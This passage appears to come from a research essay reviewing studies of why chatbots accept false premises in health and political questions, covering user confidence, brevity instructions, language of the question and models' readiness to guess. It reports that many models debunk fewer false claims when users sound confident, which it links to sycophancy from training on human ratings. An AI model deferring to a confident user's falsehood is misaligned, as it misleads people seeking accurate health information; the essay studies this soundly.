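Ordinary, accurate text may still have played a part. Half of the questions described something typical of a party conference, such as a speech, and the other half something unlikely, such as karaoke. GPT-4o accepted 18% of the typical premises but only 2% of the unlikely ones. It also rejected only 70% of premises when the two parties were the left-wing Die Linke and the centre-left SPD, compared with about 92% when the AfD was paired with Die Linke or the CDU. GPT-4o seems to have relied on how plausible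 the scene was, which it could have learned from accurate news reports. Health questions might work the same way. The premise that a common vitamin cures headaches sounds more like ordinary health advice than the premise that vaccines contain microchips, so a model might be more likely to accept it, whatever the support ratios of the two claims.

The smaller Llama model was less discriminating and accepted 43% of the unlikely premises. Minor changes in grammar also affected it more. It rejected 21% of premises in plain questions but only 9% when the question contained a word such as "possibly", while GPT-4o's rejection rate stayed between 83% and 85% across these forms.

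The wide spread between the models counts against a single cause that acts on all of them equally. GPT-4o is probably much larger than the other two, and a model that hasn't learned which party a politician belongs to has little basis for rejecting the premise. Comparing Llama and Mistral is more informative, because they are similar in size but accepted 50% and 92% of the premises. Differences in post-training could explain this gap, but so could differences in the amount of German text in their training corpora, which neither company has released.

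### Confident users and short answers

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) varied the user's tone and the length of the answer. It is a set of tests from Giskard, a French company that checks AI systems for faults. The researchers ran it on 17 models in English, French and Spanish. Three of those models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) judged all the answers by majority vote.

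One experiment varied the user's tone when presenting false or unsupported claims. An unsure user might ask "Could it be true that...", while a very confident one might write "I firmly believe that..." or cite a clever teacher. Ten of the 17 models debunked significantly fewer claims when the user sounded confident, with drops of up to 15 percentage points.

*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) suggests that this may be a by-product of training on human ratings, which can encourage sycophancy. The results fit this suggestion fairly well, since none of the three Claude models and none of the three Llama models changed significantly, which suggests that something about these developers' methods matters. But the prompts differed in more than confidence. Most of the unsure prompts included a question about whether the claim was accurate, while several of the confident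 ones contained no question, so a model may have treated those as conversation rather than as a request to check a fact.

The claims also covered much more than health. Of the 580 prompts, 48 concerned alternative medicine, 42 pseudoscientific diagnoses and 70 fictional diseases. The rest were about subjects such as UFO sightings, urban legends and legendary animals. The published comparison of tones combines all these subjects, so it doesn't show whether confident users have more or less influence on answers about medicine.

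The researchers tested the effect of brevity with questions taken from satirical news. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National won the elections. No country had such a plan, but one model named Italy and described a secret agreement between the French and Italian governments. Some prompts included a neutral instruction, while others told the model to answer concisely or in a few words. Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse when told to be brief. Gemini 1.5 Pro's failure rate rose the most, from 16% to 36%, and GPT-4o's rose from 26% to 37%.

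The simplest form of the response-style explanation predicts the opposite, that a model is right in a short answer and misleading in a long one. Dora's explanation is that a good rebuttal needs room. That can't be the whole explanation, since "no such plan exists" is only four words. An instruction to be brief may also suggest that the user wants a name or a number rather than a discussion of the question. The effect of length probably depends on what the user asks. "No" is the shortest answer to "Do magnets cure arthritis?", but it doesn't fit "How do magnets cure arthritis?" The open-ended questions in the *BMJ Open* audit suggest that long answers can do harm in other cases.

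The individual results from Le Jeune and colleagues also allow a check on whether models weak in one respect are weak in the other.

| | Brevity made the model significantly worse | No significant effect of brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Confident users made it significantly worse | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 2, DeepSeek V3 (0324), Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1 | GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 Max |
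| No significant effect of confidence | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B |

Six of the 17 models had both weaknesses. If the two were independent, we would expect between six and seven (10 × 11 ÷ 17). So these results show no sign of a single underlying habit that makes some models give way to any kind of pressure. Both effects were common across developers, but a different set of models was unaffected by each.

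A test of tone that found no significant effect could still have missed a real one. Each test compared about 227 prompts from unsure users with about 353 from confident ones. If a model debunks about 80% of claims, a test of that size would miss a true difference of five percentage points more than half the time.

Giskard later tested newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were better at debunking claims that users stated openly. They had no statistical advantage when a question contained a subtle false premise. Jia and colleagues found a similar contrast between direct and presupposing questions, although in much smaller and older chatbots. These results suggest that a model can have the information it needs to reject a claim and still not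 use it when the user takes the claim for granted.

Berenstein also compared the results with ratings from LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Models with higher ratings were generally more factual, but the ratings were almost unrelated to how well a model resisted false premises. Berenstein suggests that voters prefer models that don't contradict them. If developers tune their models to win such votes, they have little incentive to make them better at resisting false premises, and several developers could leave this weakness unfixed for the same reason. Developers have since replaced all three of the newer models, so the results may not describe current ones.

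### Instructions to check the premise

If the wording of a question can cause a failure, an added instruction may prevent it. The clearest medical example is the drug-name experiment by Chen, Gao and colleagues, in which adding permission to refuse and a reminder to recall the facts to the prompt cut the failure rate of GPT-4 and GPT-4o from 100% to 6%.

However, an instruction can also make a model say less rather than answer better, as the prompt encouraging truthfulness mostly did with GPT-3 on TruthfulQA. A fair test therefore has to count useful corrections separately from refusals. Phare's debunking test doesn't, because it counts a refusal to discuss the claim as correct.

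### One set of facts in two arrangements

Two possible answers to a question from the *BMJ Open* audit show how researchers could test for false balance. The question was which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy for treating cancer. A chatbot might answer like this:

> Here are some alternative therapies to consider:
>
> - Acupuncture, which can relieve nausea
> - Herbal medicine, although some herbs interfere with cancer drugs
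> - A balanced diet, which helps patients keep up their strength
>
> No trial has shown that an alternative therapy treats cancer better than chemotherapy, so I'd recommend speaking to your oncologist first.

Or it might use the same facts in this way:

> No trial has shown that an alternative therapy treats cancer better than chemotherapy. During treatment, acupuncture can relieve nausea, and a balanced diet helps patients keep up their strength. Some herbs interfere with cancer drugs, so it's safest to speak to your oncologist before taking any.

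The two answers are about the same length, and a program that checked each factual statement separately would give them the same score. But the list answers the question as if it were sound. It offers acupuncture in reply to a request for something better than chemotherapy, so a reader may take relief from nausea as evidence that acupuncture treats the cancer. The warning comes last and sounds like a routine disclaimer. The other answer starts with the fact that the therapies don't replace chemotherapy, then explains what they are good for.

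Researchers could use such pairs to test the response-style explanation. They would first ask a model whether acupuncture treats cancer better than chemotherapy, and request a one-word answer. If the answer is no, the model has the essential fact. They would then ask the original question many times, half of the time with an instruction to begin by stating the scientific consensus on the premise. Raters who didn't know whether the model had received the instruction would judge whether each sentence was true and what a reader would conclude from each answer. If the instruction made misleading answers much rarer, most of the failure would be due to the form of the answer.

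The result would not show where the model learned this format. It could have learned it in pretraining from articles that list natural remedies above a disclaimer, and raters who like tidy lists could have reinforced it. Lists are at least a plausible cause of *shared* failures, because using them was one of the habits models had most in common in the comparison by Qiu and colleagues. To test whether the list format itself causes the failures, researchers could also require a list but put the correction above it. If that worked as well as prose, the position of the correction would matter more than the list format.

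### The language of the question

Translating a question changes its form more than any rewording does, but it also changes which training text is relevant. Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, had GPT-4o mini translate 1,975 nutrition and health claims to test seven models in 21 languages. The claims came from official British and European registers of statements that food companies may use. The models had to answer 1 if the evidence supported a claim and 0 if it did not.

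On average, the models misjudged 3% of the claims in English, 2% in Portuguese, 8% in Korean and 11% in Persian. Accuracy tended to be lower in languages whose grammar is less like that of English. The decline was steepest for Mistral and Microsoft's Phi-4.

Regulators had authorised every claim in this part of the study, so a model could only go wrong by rejecting a true claim, not by endorsing misinformation. A model that answered 1 every time would have scored 100%. The lower scores in Persian could reflect less knowledge or a higher threshold for accepting claims. A higher threshold might even protect Persian speakers from false claims, but the test can't show whether it does.

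The effects of language and data are especially hard to separate here. A question in Persian probably makes a model rely more on Persian text, which is scarcer in most corpora and may have different support ratios. Models may also have had less post-training in Persian, so their answering habits could differ. Garg and Fetzer translated the instructions as well as the claims, so a model might have misunderstood the task instead of the claim. Translation errors are also possible but probably minor, because claims that the researchers translated back into English were very close in meaning to the originals.

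A better experiment would vary these elements one at a time. Researchers could give Persian instructions with an English claim, then English instructions with a Persian claim. They could also add the relevant evidence to the prompt in Persian. If the gap then disappeared, missing knowledge would be the most likely explanation. The experiment would need false claims as well as true ones, ideally with a support ratio measured in each language.

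Garg and Fetzer did use false claims in a separate, English-only test. The seven models judged whether 9,088 claims from an American collection of fact-checked health statements were true or false, with error rates from 28% to 44%. The original collection had 6,176 true claims and 3,570 false ones. If the tested claims had a similar balance, a program that always answered "true" would have been wrong about 37% of the time, which is better than the weakest model's 44%.

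The models did best on claims about COVID-19 and on text from Fox News and the CDC, the American public health agency. They did worst on general health and on abstracts from *Nature*. Garg and Fetzer propose three explanations. First, news text is abundant in web corpora, while *Nature*'s paywalled prose is rare. Second, news claims are short and direct, while abstracts pack several hedged findings into one sentence. Third, developers worked hard to counter COVID-19 myths through moderation and fine-tuning but did less about other topics.

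The study can't show which of these explanations is right, because the sources differed in all of these ways at once. The researchers consider sentence complexity too minor to explain the gap, since controlling for each claim's reading level barely changed the comparison between models. But every model judged the same claims, so reading level could hardly have affected that comparison. A stronger test would be to rewrite the *Nature* findings as short, direct statements and check whether accuracy rose. The facts and the models would stay the same, so an improvement would suggest that the form of the text contributed to the gap.

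### Readiness to guess

A chatbot that doesn't know an answer can say so or guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks reward guessing, which should push every developer's models toward it. Recent measurements show that some models still guess more often than others.

The measurements come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of factual questions in six fields, including health and law. Artificial Analysis is a company that compares AI models. Its "hallucination rate" is

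guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

The rate describes only how a model handles the questions it fails to answer correctly. The table combines this source with two of the company's articles from autumn 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. Effort is a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers.

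| Model | Developer | Effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |

Knowing more doesn't seem to stop models from guessing. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable was wrong on about 12% of the questions and neither right nor wrong on another 9%. That would make its guessing rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, about 57%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of only 8%, so a model doesn't need much knowledge to avoid guessing.

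The rate can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose only modestly. These figures come from an older set of questions and are not comparable with those in the table. This is not a controlled experiment, because the two models may have differed in many ways, including their training data. Comparing the two results for Gemini 4 Carbon is closer to a controlled experiment, because only the effort differs.

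These large differences make it hard to attribute the failures of all current chatbots to a shared readiness to guess. Guessing could help explain errors that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models share, but it poorly explains errors that Gemini 4 Argon also makes. It may have been a better explanation in early 2025, when the five chatbots in the *BMJ Open* audit declined to answer only two of 250 questions.

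"Guessing" is also a slightly misleading name for what the test measures. If a model has learned from its corpus that fluoride causes cancer and confidently says so, that answer counts towards the rate just as an invented date does. A model with a low rate on specialized factual questions may therefore still repeat popular falsehoods, because it may not recognize them as gaps in its knowledge.

Researchers could therefore use the difference between the models to test the pretraining explanation, by asking GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon about obscure medical facts and about refuted claims with high support ratios. If guessing causes most of the errors, Argon should make far fewer than Astra on both kinds of question. If false text causes the errors about refuted claims, Argon should still abstain on the obscure facts but repeat many of the same falsehoods as Astra.
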